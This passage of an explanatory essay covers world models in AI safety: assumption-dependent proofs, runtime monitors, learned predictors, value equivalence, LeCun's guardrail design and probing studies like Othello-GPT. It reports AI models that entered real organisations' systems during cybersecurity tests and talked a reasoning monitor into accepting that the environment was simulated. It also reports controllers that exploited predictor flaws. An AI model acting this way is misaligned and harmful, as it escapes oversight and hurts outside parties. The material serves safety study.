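Ammann concedes Dickson's point for a large part of the world. She considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for well-understood areas such as electricity grids and supply chains. In a reply to her post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about the need for rigorous guarantees on current and near-future AI when asked why it matters. Ammann argues that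 the approach matters because many narrow applications could add up, and because securing power, water and software would limit the damage a rogue AI or person could do. That is a good reason to build these applications, but separate guarantees about infrastructure do not amount to a guarantee about a general-purpose AI.

Omohundro also repeated the 2023 paper's argument that powerful AI will find the flaws in any system that lacks a proof of safety. Even if a proof is necessary for that reason, it is not sufficient, because a powerful AI could also look for weaknesses in the proof's assumptions.

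### Watching the assumptions

Runtime monitoring is the reply that most directly addresses model error. In Dalrymple's plan, a monitor compares events with the model as they happen, with a cautious backup policy in reserve. This can make up for a model that is sometimes wrong, provided the monitor detects the error in time.

Suppose it catches 99 of every 100 model errors early enough for the robot to stop safely. The rate of uncaught errors then falls from one in a million to one in 100 million per second, and the 30-day bound rises from 0.07 to 0.97. The hospital would also need evidence for the 99-in-100 figure, which it could perhaps get by staging errors.

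Some assumptions are much easier to monitor than others. If a software update delays the robot's arrival in the corridor, the robot's clock will show the delay on the first trip. A resuscitation team running at 6 metres per second is harder to handle, because the sensors' range extends 3 metres beyond the ends of the corridor and the team enters half a second after coming into range. In that time, the monitor has to detect that the team is moving too fast and the robot has to brake.

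The fallback needs to be safe too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous, so they propose a backup system that follows fewer rules and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

Ammann answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees will at best cover short periods with a similar arrangement. In a "black-box simplex" design, an advanced controller drives the robot efficiently, and a baseline controller might only slow down, stop and reverse. The verifier must repeatedly show that after the next couple of steps the baseline controller could still bring the robot back to safety. If it cannot show this, the baseline controller takes over. The verifier therefore need not prove the advanced controller safe for a whole shift.

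Short guarantees can therefore be useful, but they do not stop model error from accumulating. Thirty one-day guarantees of 0.92 multiply to 0.07, the same as a single 30-day guarantee, unless somebody finds and corrects errors in between.

Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, called runtime monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This criticism is fair when writers use the word "guarantee" without stating its conditions. If the guarantee depends on stated assumptions, there is good reason to monitor whether they hold.

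### Tests that were not isolated

A series of failures in 2026 shows what can happen when an assumption goes unchecked. AI companies test how well their models can attack computers by giving them fictional targets. If the test environment is cut off from the internet, an attack inside it cannot reach anyone outside. That conditional is hardly open to doubt, but the safety of the tests also depended on the environment actually being cut off. No formal proof was involved, and describing the case in terms of these two premises is an interpretation, not the company's analysis.

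*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four incidents in which models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An earlier report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), traced the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests, neither of which knew about the open connection. The report concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped to reveal the connection sooner.

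Anthropic also blamed the models' behaviour, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It regards isolation as only one of several necessary protections, but believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

The models found that open connection because they were searching for a way to reach their target. A passive program could have run beside it for years without using it. An error rate measured in ordinary use may therefore be far too low an estimate of ε for an AI that looks for openings. The ε in the formula has to hold for the behaviour of the deployed system.

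Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident that worried it most. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this conclusion. A monitor needs evidence independent of the assumption it is checking, which a record of traffic leaving the test network could have provided here.

### What cheap proof changes

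The proof premise has become much easier to establish since Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds objected. Cook (2026) observes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that producing machine-checkable proofs was excruciatingly tedious until very recently. In September 2026 OpenAI published a machine-checkable proof alongside its ordinary proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) followed in October with a broad range of new results and proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

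Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) announced results that included a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry and analysis that is much harder than the corridor proof. Zhang Jing (2026) reported in a Chinese news article, *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, that the model produced the proof on 18 October and that the Lean version was ready the next day.

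Dickson had expected AI to help with proving theorems, and thought the greatest difficulties came earlier, in writing the model and the specification. The new results do not remove those difficulties. For example, OpenAI's proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations sometimes make a fluid's speed infinite at some points, which Scientific American called "impossible in nature". Engineers can still use the equations where they work, but no proof checker could have detected that real water behaves differently, because that is not a fact about the equations.

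The other result concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Computer scientists generally believed it, and Zhang Jing reports that hundreds of papers relied on it to show that problems in fields from databases to computational biology were hard. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved it false. The papers' proofs that a problem is hard if the hypothesis is true are still valid, but they no longer give a reason to think the problem is hard.

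When proofs are easy to produce, they can help with coverage indirectly. The hospital could ask for hundreds of proofs under slightly different assumptions and see where they fail. It would soon learn that the proof fails for anyone slightly faster than 3 metres per second. If engineers extended the sensors' reach to 6 metres, the same argument would cover the running resuscitation team. Ammann similarly suggests that AI could generate surprising counterexamples to a draft model, while people continue to audit the model itself. An AI can work out how much depends on nobody exceeding 6 metres per second, but somebody still has to find out how fast people run in this hospital.

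### What the safety officer has to check

Running the proof checker is quicker than reading the theorem, but the officer has to do both, because the checker will accept a correct proof even if the theorem states a much weaker rule than the one the hospital wanted.

The robot in the corridor must also match the one described in the proof. Dickson raised this problem too, pointing out that a buyer cannot tell by looking at a machine whether its circuits match those in the proof or whether it has a hidden backdoor. Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie the certificate to a particular system. She accepts that people would also have to be able to trust the hardware, which is another assumption.

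To check coverage, the officer can take each variable in the specification and ask what could change it. For the corridor, the officer would ask how a person could be inside it one second after the robot saw that it was empty. Nurses, porters and cleaners should take part, because they know about the linen lift. This exercise is very close to the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommended, and the hospital has to do it even if it has a proof.

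Each assumption then needs evidence of its own, and a way to notice if it stops being true:

| Assumption in the corridor proof | Evidence before the robot starts | Check while it works |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second | Timing staff, including emergency teams; this one will probably fail | Tracking people's speed, though the warning may come too late |
| A closed side door takes more than a second to open wide enough for a person | A stopwatch test of every door | Comparing camera images taken less than a second apart |
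| The robot is inside one second after the check | Timed runs with a full load and a low battery | The robot's own clock |
| The robot makes at most 400 checks in a shift | None needed if the software enforces it | A counter that keeps the robot out of the corridor after 400 |
| The sensors are faulty at no more than one check in 4 million | Component tests and long trials | A second sensor of a different type, which may miss faults that affect both |

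The supplier's documents should state each error rate's unit of time, the conditions under which it was measured, and whether it is conditional on no earlier error. A rate of one in a million per second is 28,800 times as high as one in a million per eight-hour shift.

The officer also needs to know which changes to the building, the staff's routines or the robot's software would invalidate the proof, and who has to report them, because the person who orders new door closers may never have heard of the proof.

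## The world model as a learned predictor used for planning

For a safety proof, engineers write the world model and a verifier reasons with it. In reinforcement learning, the model is usually a neural network trained on recorded experience, and the agent uses it to choose actions. A learned predictor of the hospital corridor would be trained on months of video instead of being built from a floor plan and timed walking speeds. The engineers would not have to list every door and walking speed, but the safety officer would then have no list to check.

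### From a camera image to a decision

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in the survey *World Models*, define a learned predictor as a system that approximates

p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here o is an observation and r is the reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. In practice, s is usually the agent's internal summary of what it has seen and done so far. A robot that plans with such a predictor repeats five steps:

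1. An encoder network compresses the latest camera image, together with what the robot has stored from earlier ones, into a short list of numbers.
2. For each possible action (wait, go forward, turn back), the predictor returns a likely next list of numbers and a reward.
3. The robot feeds each predicted state back into the predictor with a further action, and so on for perhaps 20 steps. The result is a rollout.
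4. It adds up the predicted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
5. It takes the first action of the best-scoring rollout, looks at the corridor again, and starts over.

The manufacturer can instead train a policy on millions of rollouts, and the finished robot then acts without running the predictor. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that such a policy can still carry biases from the rollouts it was trained on. The predictor's mistakes may therefore still affect how the hospital's robot behaves, even though the robot doesn't contain the predictor.

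A network can predict single steps well and still produce poor rollouts, because after the first step each prediction starts from another prediction rather than a real image. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat single-step prediction and multi-step rollouts as separate levels of ability. They call a system a simulator only if its multi-step rollouts respond to actions and obey the laws of the domain.

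### An agent that practised in its own predictions

The best-known demonstration used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the scenario.

In *World Models* (2018), a longer version of their paper on recurrent world models, Ha and Schmidhuber built the agent from three networks. They first recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random, then used the recordings to train two of the networks. The vision network, V, compresses each frame into 64 numbers, and the memory network, M, predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the agent dies. M gives a probability distribution over what may come next, so the same moment can continue in different ways. The controller, C, has only 1,088 parameters and uses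 the outputs of V and M to choose each move. An evolutionary algorithm tested many versions of C inside M, without the real game, and kept those that survived longest.

When Ha and Schmidhuber ran the best controller in the real game, it survived for an average of 1,092 steps, compared with 820 for the best entry on the public leaderboard.

Some earlier controllers had instead learned to exploit errors in M. They moved in ways that stopped M's monsters from firing at all during some rollouts, or made fireballs vanish as they formed, which no movement can do in Doom. The controllers had an unusual advantage in finding these errors because C receives M's internal state as an input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the memory of the game engine.

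To make cheating harder, they raised M's temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Score inside the predictor | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
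| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |

Choosing a controller by its imagined score would have selected the one with the worst real score. The two controllers trained at the lowest temperatures did no better than random moves.

In the first row, at a temperature of 0.1, M's monsters never fire, whatever the player does, so the controller could not learn to dodge. This row is often quoted as an example of an agent outwitting its model, but the controller did not have to exploit any flaw in M to survive, because M had left out the hazard. With the vanishing fireballs, M included the hazard and the controller found a way to remove it that worked only in the model. Both failures produce an excellent imagined score.

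The temperature of 1.15 also came from testing the controllers in the real game. Such tests are harmless in Doom, but a hospital would have to run the equivalent ones in a corridor with people in it.

### Dreamer 4

A half-trained robot can make mistakes without hurting anyone if it practises inside a learned world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) gives this as a reason for Dreamer 4, the latest in a line of agents that learn this way.

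Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, without interacting with the game. First, one network learned to compress the video and another to predict how it continues after each mouse movement and key press. The system then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, it improved its policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts generated by the second network.

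The hardest test was to obtain a diamond, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. It was the first agent to obtain a diamond after learning only from recordings.

The researchers also tested the predictor separately from the agent by having a person play inside it. The person could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier predictor. When the player placed a few blocks in the earlier predictor, it soon filled the scene with large structures nobody had built. Dreamer 4's main limit is memory, since its predictions draw on only the last 9.6 seconds. If a delivery robot's predictor had the same limit, its rollouts could omit a patient who had stepped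 behind a pillar ten seconds earlier.

Several design choices in Dreamer 4 guard against overly optimistic predictions. Half of the training data consists of clips in which a player completes a task, but the predictor learns its dynamics only from the other half, a uniform sample of all play, "to avoid optimistic generations". The predictor has no access to the task the agent is attempting. If it did, it could learn from successful players that people who want a diamond tend to get one regardless of their actions. During the last phase of training, a penalty keeps the policy close to the one that imitates people.

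### MuZero and the details that earn no reward

Dreamer 4 learns to reproduce the picture on the screen, whereas DeepMind's MuZero predicts only what its planner uses. MuZero played several games at a superhuman level without being given the rules. Its first network turns the current position into an internal state. A second takes that state and a move, and returns the next internal state and the reward. A third takes any internal state and estimates the value of the position and which moves are worth considering. A search program uses the three networks to look ahead through many sequences of moves. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and moves with those from real play and search, but does not check whether the internal state resembles the board.

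Researchers call a model that passes this kind of test value equivalent. Take a set of policies and a set of value functions v, which assign each state an estimate of future reward. A model with rewards r̂ and transition function P̂ is value equivalent to the real environment if, for every state s, every policy π in the first set and every v in the second,

E[r̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′)] = E[r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)]

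The sums run over next states s′, and E averages over the actions π might choose. Each side is the score a planner calculates when looking one step ahead, so a planner that uses only these policies and values gets the same scores from the model as from the world. P̂ can be wrong about anything that does not change these scores.

Suppose the delivery robot's score depends only on how many deliveries arrive on time, with one point for each. A patient is sitting on the corridor floor against the wall, and the robot can squeeze past without slowing down. Because the delivery arrives on time with or without the patient there, a value-equivalent predictor can use the same internal state for both situations. Plans made with it will earn as many points as plans made with a perfect model, but nobody could tell from that state whether the patient is there. If the patient blocked the way, the predictor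 would have to represent some obstacle, because the delay would lose the robot points.

Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to choose safely. Their definition of a world model therefore includes predicting a safety cost as well as the reward. If the robot loses points for passing within half a metre of anyone, training to predict that penalty encourages the predictor to keep track of the patient. This works only for hazards that occur in the training data. If no robot in the recordings ever met someone sitting on the floor, the predictor can't learn about that hazard from the safety cost.

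Reconstructing the whole image does not fully solve the problem either. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) explains that reconstruction can make an agent focus on details that are visually rich but irrelevant to the task. It announces Dreamer-CDP, a variant that does not use reconstruction. A patterned floor fills more of the image than a person at the far end of the corridor, so a network that minimises its average error over the image gains more from reproducing the floor accurately.

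### How far a small error can spread

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how far a predicted score can be from the real one. It assumes that:

- every reward lies between 0 and R, and the predictor has the rewards right;
- the discount γ is less than 1, and the same policy acts in the model and in the world;
- for every state and action, the predicted and real probabilities of the next state differ by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any event.

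Let V(s) be the expected total of discounted rewards from state s in the world, and V̂(s) the same total in the model. Then for every s,

|V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because it enters the bound twice. From any point on, the agent can earn at most R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ), so misplacing a fraction ε of the probability at one step can change the total by at most εR/(1 − γ). The predictor can make such an error at every step, and summing over steps with discounting multiplies this by γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ).

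With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and R = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. Totals run from 0 to 100, so an error of one part in a thousand per step can shift the score by about a tenth of the scale. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 99, which covers nearly the full scale and is too loose to be useful. Dreamer 4 uses a longer horizon, with γ = 0.997, so ε = 0.001 allows an error of a third of the scale.

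A planner can lose up to twice the bound, here 19.8, because it may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one.

The same reasoning applies to forbidden entries, which the safety officer cares about more than points. Suppose the "reward" is 1 when the robot first enters an occupied corridor, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. The total can then be at most 1, and the bound shrinks to γε/(1 − γ), or 0.099. The predicted chance of a forbidden entry, with later entries counting for less, could still be wrong by almost ten percentage points. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would require an ε of about one in a million.

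The third assumption is very hard to establish. It covers every state and action, including ones that no recording contains, so no finite test can confirm it without further assumptions. Total variation can also be large when an error in physical position is harmless. If a nurse's next position is certain and the predictor always puts her one millimetre away from it, ε is 1, the worst possible value. Other versions of the lemma measure how far apart the predicted and real states are, but they assume that nearby states have similar values. That assumption can fail at the entrance to the corridor, where a few centimetres can separate a forbidden entry from a safe stop.

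### Why average accuracy misleads

Manufacturers can easily measure how often a predictor is right on recordings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes this statistical fit from model error, which the survey judges by the effect on planning. A predictor's results on these two measures can differ greatly.

Suppose that at the busiest time of day the robot can choose among 1,000 routes, counting different departure times as different routes, and that somebody is in the way on every one. The predictor is right about 999 of them, an accuracy of 99.9%, but wrongly predicts that the last is clear. The planner looks for a clear route, so it chooses that one and sends the robot into a person when the robot should have waited.

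This is model exploitation, and it requires no intention to cheat. A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted score tends to pick one whose score is mistakenly high. How much harm this does depends on the alternatives. If 500 routes were clear and the bad route looked just as good, a planner that broke ties at random would pick the bad one once in 501 times on average. But if the bad route also looked like the fastest, the planner would pick it every time.

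Considering more routes makes the problem worse, even if the predictor's accuracy stays the same. Suppose again that every route is blocked, and that the predictor has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly rating each one as clear. A planner that considers ten routes has a 1% chance of finding at least one rated clear. That chance rises to 9.5% with 100 routes, 63% with 1,000, and more than 99.9% with 10,000.

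The recordings also come from what the robot or its human driver did before. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a policy which does well in the model usually fails in reality because it visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. For example, recordings of cautious driving show little about what happens when a robot rushes through a closing gap.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their makers, many of them loopholes in a task or its environment. They conclude that such behaviour is common and that the abilities of modern AI models can make these failures worse.

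### Making the planner avoid what it cannot predict

One remedy is to gather data in the situations the planner steers toward. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggest repeatedly running the agent in the real environment, storing what happens, and retraining the predictor and the controller. Each round corrects errors that the previous controller encountered. In a hospital, the robot would have to encounter them among patients, unless the manufacturer built a mock corridor and hired people to walk through it.

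MOPO, which Wang and colleagues cite as a defence against errors in predicted dynamics, works with recordings alone. It makes the planner pay for relying on doubtful predictions:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the predictor's uncertainty about what follows action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The reasoning behind the simulation lemma shows that if u is never smaller than the predictor's true error in total variation, and λ is at least γR/(1 − γ), then a policy's total in the penalised model is a lower bound on its real total.

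With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, that λ is 99, so an uncertainty of 1% cancels almost the whole reward for a step. Engineers therefore tend to choose a smaller λ by trial and give up the guarantee. The estimate u is the weaker part. It typically comes from several networks trained on the same recordings. If a side door never opens in those recordings, the networks may all confidently predict that it will stay shut, and the penalty will then be close to zero where it is needed. Wang and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates can themselves get worse under distribution shift.

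Later methods are designed to depend less on such estimates. COMBO, a successor to MOPO, lowers the value it assigns to situations that appear in rollouts but not in the recordings. The penalty in Dreamer 4 that keeps the policy close to human play has a similar effect. These methods give up some good plans to avoid bad ones, and they protect the robot best in places that resemble its recordings.

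### Predictors that generate video

Interactive video generators are learned predictors on a much larger scale. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a scene that a person can move through, and continues the video in response to each command. These generators learn from many kinds of video, so they can show places that no engineer has modelled. Hafner and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the generators still had difficulty with the precise physics of objects, which limited their use for training agents. The researchers could not compare Dreamer 4 directly with Genie 3, because Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button.

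The range of actions a world model covers matters for safety. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a "world model" that generates up to a minute of video with precise camera control and reconstructs real scenes in three dimensions. Moving the camera changes the view but does not push a trolley or make a nurse step back. A generator could show the hospital corridor perfectly from every angle without predicting how people react when a robot comes through the door.

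One advantage of these systems over MuZero is that people can watch their predictions. An inspector may notice a trolley passing through a wall. But Wang and colleagues warn that a convincing picture may hide errors of cause and effect. The inspector would find it harder to notice that people in the video always step aside in time.

### LeCun's case for control through planning

Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years, argues that planning with a learned predictor would make AI controllable. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes his design as six modules. A perception module estimates the current state, the world model predicts the results of imagined actions, a cost module scores those results, and an actor looks for the best sequence of actions. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator that prepares the rest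 for the task.

The safety argument rests on the costs. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) divides them into a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and a guardrail objective made of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The system looks for the actions that minimise

task cost(predicted states) + guardrail cost(predicted states)

Since every action comes from this search, the guardrail applies to everything the system does. People can also change the task without retraining the predictor. The title of LeCun's (2024) Harvard lecture describes machines that plan and have common sense "yet are steerable and safe". According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects built-in guardrails to make such systems safe by construction, and compares the task to making aeroplanes safe through careful engineering and regulation.

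The online essay *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* argues that this design would make AI much easier to interpret, because the planning is explicit and the world model only predicts. After an accident, the hospital could look up which future the robot had predicted when it set off, and tell whether the prediction was wrong or whether the cost function had allowed a bad outcome that the robot had predicted.

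The same essay objects that LeCun leaves the guardrail costs unspecified. In the corridor example, someone has to express "never enter while anyone is there" as a function of the predictor's internal state. LeCun favours the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of a scene rather than its pixels, so the guardrail can respond to a person only if the summary includes that person. If the guardrail is a trained network, the planner can exploit its errors too.

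Adding the two costs also lets the system trade one against the other. If each minute of delay costs 1 and entering an occupied corridor costs 50, the robot will go in rather than wait an hour. An infinite guardrail cost would prevent this, but a robot that minimises expected cost would then not move whenever the predictor gave any chance of meeting someone. The hospital would have to choose an acceptable probability of meeting someone, and would then depend on the predictor to estimate the actual probability correctly.

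The most serious objection is that both costs in the formula apply to predicted states. If the predictor wrongly rates the route through the corridor as clear, the guardrail cost is zero, and the robot enters the corridor in full compliance with its objectives. Wang and colleagues similarly say that any planner that finds no violations in its model may still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event. Making the guardrail immutable stops the AI from rewriting its goals, but it does not correct a wrong prediction. LeCun's argument therefore shows how to make an AI pursue the outcomes people specify, provided it can predict them. The comparison with aeroplanes fairly describes the work that remains, since engineers did not make aircraft safe by instructing the autopilot not to crash.

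LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to pursue this approach. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that it raised about $1 billion in its first funding round. In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's training target but showed that current models remain brittle. In September, TechCrunch used AMI as an example of secrecy among world-model companies, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

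*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a single network that both proposes actions and predicts their results. Compared with earlier JEPA planners, the network raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve touching objects and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, while planning 32 times faster. These results are good evidence that the architecture can plan, but they do not test whether a guardrail holds when a prediction is wrong.

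### Checking a robot that plans with a predictor

A safety officer who hears that the robot's predictor is 99.9% accurate should ask for its accuracy on the plans the robot chose. The manufacturer can save the prediction behind each decision to enter the corridor and compare it with what the robot found there. If a mock corridor with actors produces 3,000 entries and none is forbidden, the officer can be 95% confident that the rate of forbidden entries is below about 1 in 1,000 under those conditions. Wang and colleagues recommend similar evidence, including how predicted violations compare with real ones and how often the planner enters situations that the data do not cover.

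Some tests can reveal what the predictor leaves out. The officer can stage the same scene twice, once with a person sitting against the wall and once without. If the robot's predictions are identical, no guardrail that depends on them can protect that person. In another test, an actor can stand out of sight for longer than the predictor's memory lasts and then step out. The officer can also open a door that stays shut in every recording and check whether the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty rises as it should.

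The officer also needs to know how far ahead the robot plans, and how quickly its predictions get worse over that time. Accuracy over the next second is weak evidence of accuracy over a 20-second rollout. If the manufacturer used the predictor only for training, there will be no saved predictions to compare, and the officer will have to judge the policy by its behaviour in the real building. It still helps to know which situations the predictor got wrong, so that the officer can stage those first.

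All of this covers ordinary mistakes, but someone who deliberately feeds the robot misleading images can cause errors that actors in a mock corridor would never produce.

The results apply only to the predictor and planner that were tested together. If an update lets the robot compare 10,000 routes instead of 100, the officer should repeat the tests, even if the predictor has not changed.

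## The world model as a representation inside a neural network

If the manufacturer trains a single network to turn camera images into motor commands, the robot has no separate predictor to examine. Researchers who think the network has formed a world model have to look for it in the network's internal activity.

### What the definition requires

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg turn the idea of reading the state of the world from a network's activity into an exact definition. They cut the network in two. The real corridor, w, produces a camera image, α(w). The first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into internal activity, a long list of numbers. The second part, f₂, turns those numbers into a motor command. The network contains a world model if some function g satisfies

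g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here φ(w) is the simplified description of the corridor. For the robot, it could be "occupied" or "empty", as a person standing there would judge it. The two sides need to agree only approximately, because real networks make mistakes.

Both g and φ have to be simple. Otherwise g could be another large network that computed the answer itself, and its success would show only that f₁ had preserved the information in the image. Researchers often require g to be linear, meaning it multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They find the weights by training a probe on examples with known answers.

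The definition is about how a network works, so good performance alone doesn't satisfy it. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves in a table, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Others, such as Keyon Vafa and colleagues, test for world models using only behaviour.

Three further conditions rule out cases that meet the definition trivially:

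| Condition | What it requires | A robot that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function can read the same fact from the input | A motion detector in the corridor feeds its signal to the network, which only passes it on |
| Emergent | No equally simple function can read the fact from the output | Engineers trained the network to switch on a lamp when the corridor is occupied, so the task forces it to represent occupancy |
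| Causal | Some aspect of the output depends on the represented fact | One part of the activity contains the corridor's occupancy, but f₂ uses only the other part |

To test the causal condition, researchers choose an aspect of the output, such as whether the robot goes or waits, and check whether the represented fact determines it. That aspect has to vary, because otherwise a robot that always waits would pass. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this with a network trained on Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed the neuron at one value and positive reviews when they fixed it at another. The neuron determined the tone of the text but not the next letter, so it was a causal world model but not a complete one.

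Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also call a world model local if it works only for some states of the world. For example, a network might represent occupancy by day but not at night. Allowing local models loosens the definition, but it stops people from treating a result for some conditions as a result for all of them. They suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

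The learned and emergent conditions help answer a scientific question about what training produces. The safety officer doesn't need them, because a motion detector or a warning lamp is useful in a hospital even if it shows nothing interesting about the network. The officer needs to know whether the robot acts on the fact and under what circumstances the network represents it.

These conditions all concern the present state of the world, not the effects of actions, so a network could meet them without representing who will be in the corridor a second later. Some networks do represent more than the present. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess program Leela Chess Zero internally represents good future moves, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

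### A probe that is 97% accurate

Suppose the manufacturer reports that a probe detects "corridor occupied" from the robot's network with 97% accuracy, and that somebody is in the corridor 3% of the time, so 300 of 10,000 test images show an occupied corridor. A probe that always outputs "empty", regardless of the network's activations, would be correct on the other 9,700 images, which is also 97% accuracy.

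| | Always answers "empty" | A probe that finds something |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied corridors missed, out of 300 | 300 | 30 |
| Empty corridors called occupied, out of 9,700 | 0 | 270 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 97% |

Accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these two probes, so the officer has to ask for the two kinds of error separately. A probe that always gives the same answer could not reach 99% accuracy, but a probe with that accuracy could still miss 100 of the 300 occupied corridors. The better probe in the table is good evidence that the network represents occupancy, but it is a poor sensor. It misses someone in about one image in 333, while the corridor proof allowed sensors to fail in at most one check in 4 million.

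Researchers also compare a trained network with an untrained one of the same design. An untrained network has random weights, but its activations still contain much of the information in the input, and a probe can often use it. In the best-known experiment of this kind, probes on an untrained network were right about three-quarters of the time.

### Othello-GPT

That experiment used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move turns over any opposing discs it traps in a line, so a single move can change many squares. The list of moves therefore determines the board position but doesn't show it directly.

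In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one. The training data didn't include the rules or describe the board. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether the model had simply memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

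They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong for about half the squares. At the best layer, the probes were wrong this often:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe was only slightly more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one, whereas the nonlinear probe recovered the board from the trained network almost perfectly. But the nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it might have computed the board itself, a doubt that the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises again. The same probe did badly on the untrained network, which partly answers this doubt.

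Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents each square as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. A linear probe for these categories classified 99.6% of squares correctly. The original linear probe had failed because it was trained to detect black and white instead. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move, and no linear function can combine two separate facts in that way. A verifier whose probe finds nothing may likewise have tested for a fact in human terms that the network represents in different terms.

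To test whether Othello-GPT used the represented board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the network's activity until the probe's output for one square switched to a different colour, then let the network finish its calculation. They compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's highest-ranked moves, and counted every legal move left out and every illegal one included. The average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, against 2.59. Those boards can't have appeared in training, so this is strong evidence that Othello-GPT works out its moves from the represented board.

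Nanda and colleagues got similar results, with an average of 0.10 errors, by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's activity. Both teams had to edit several layers, because after an edit to only one, later layers could restore the original board from information the edit had not touched. An intervention may therefore fail only because the researchers edited too little of the network.

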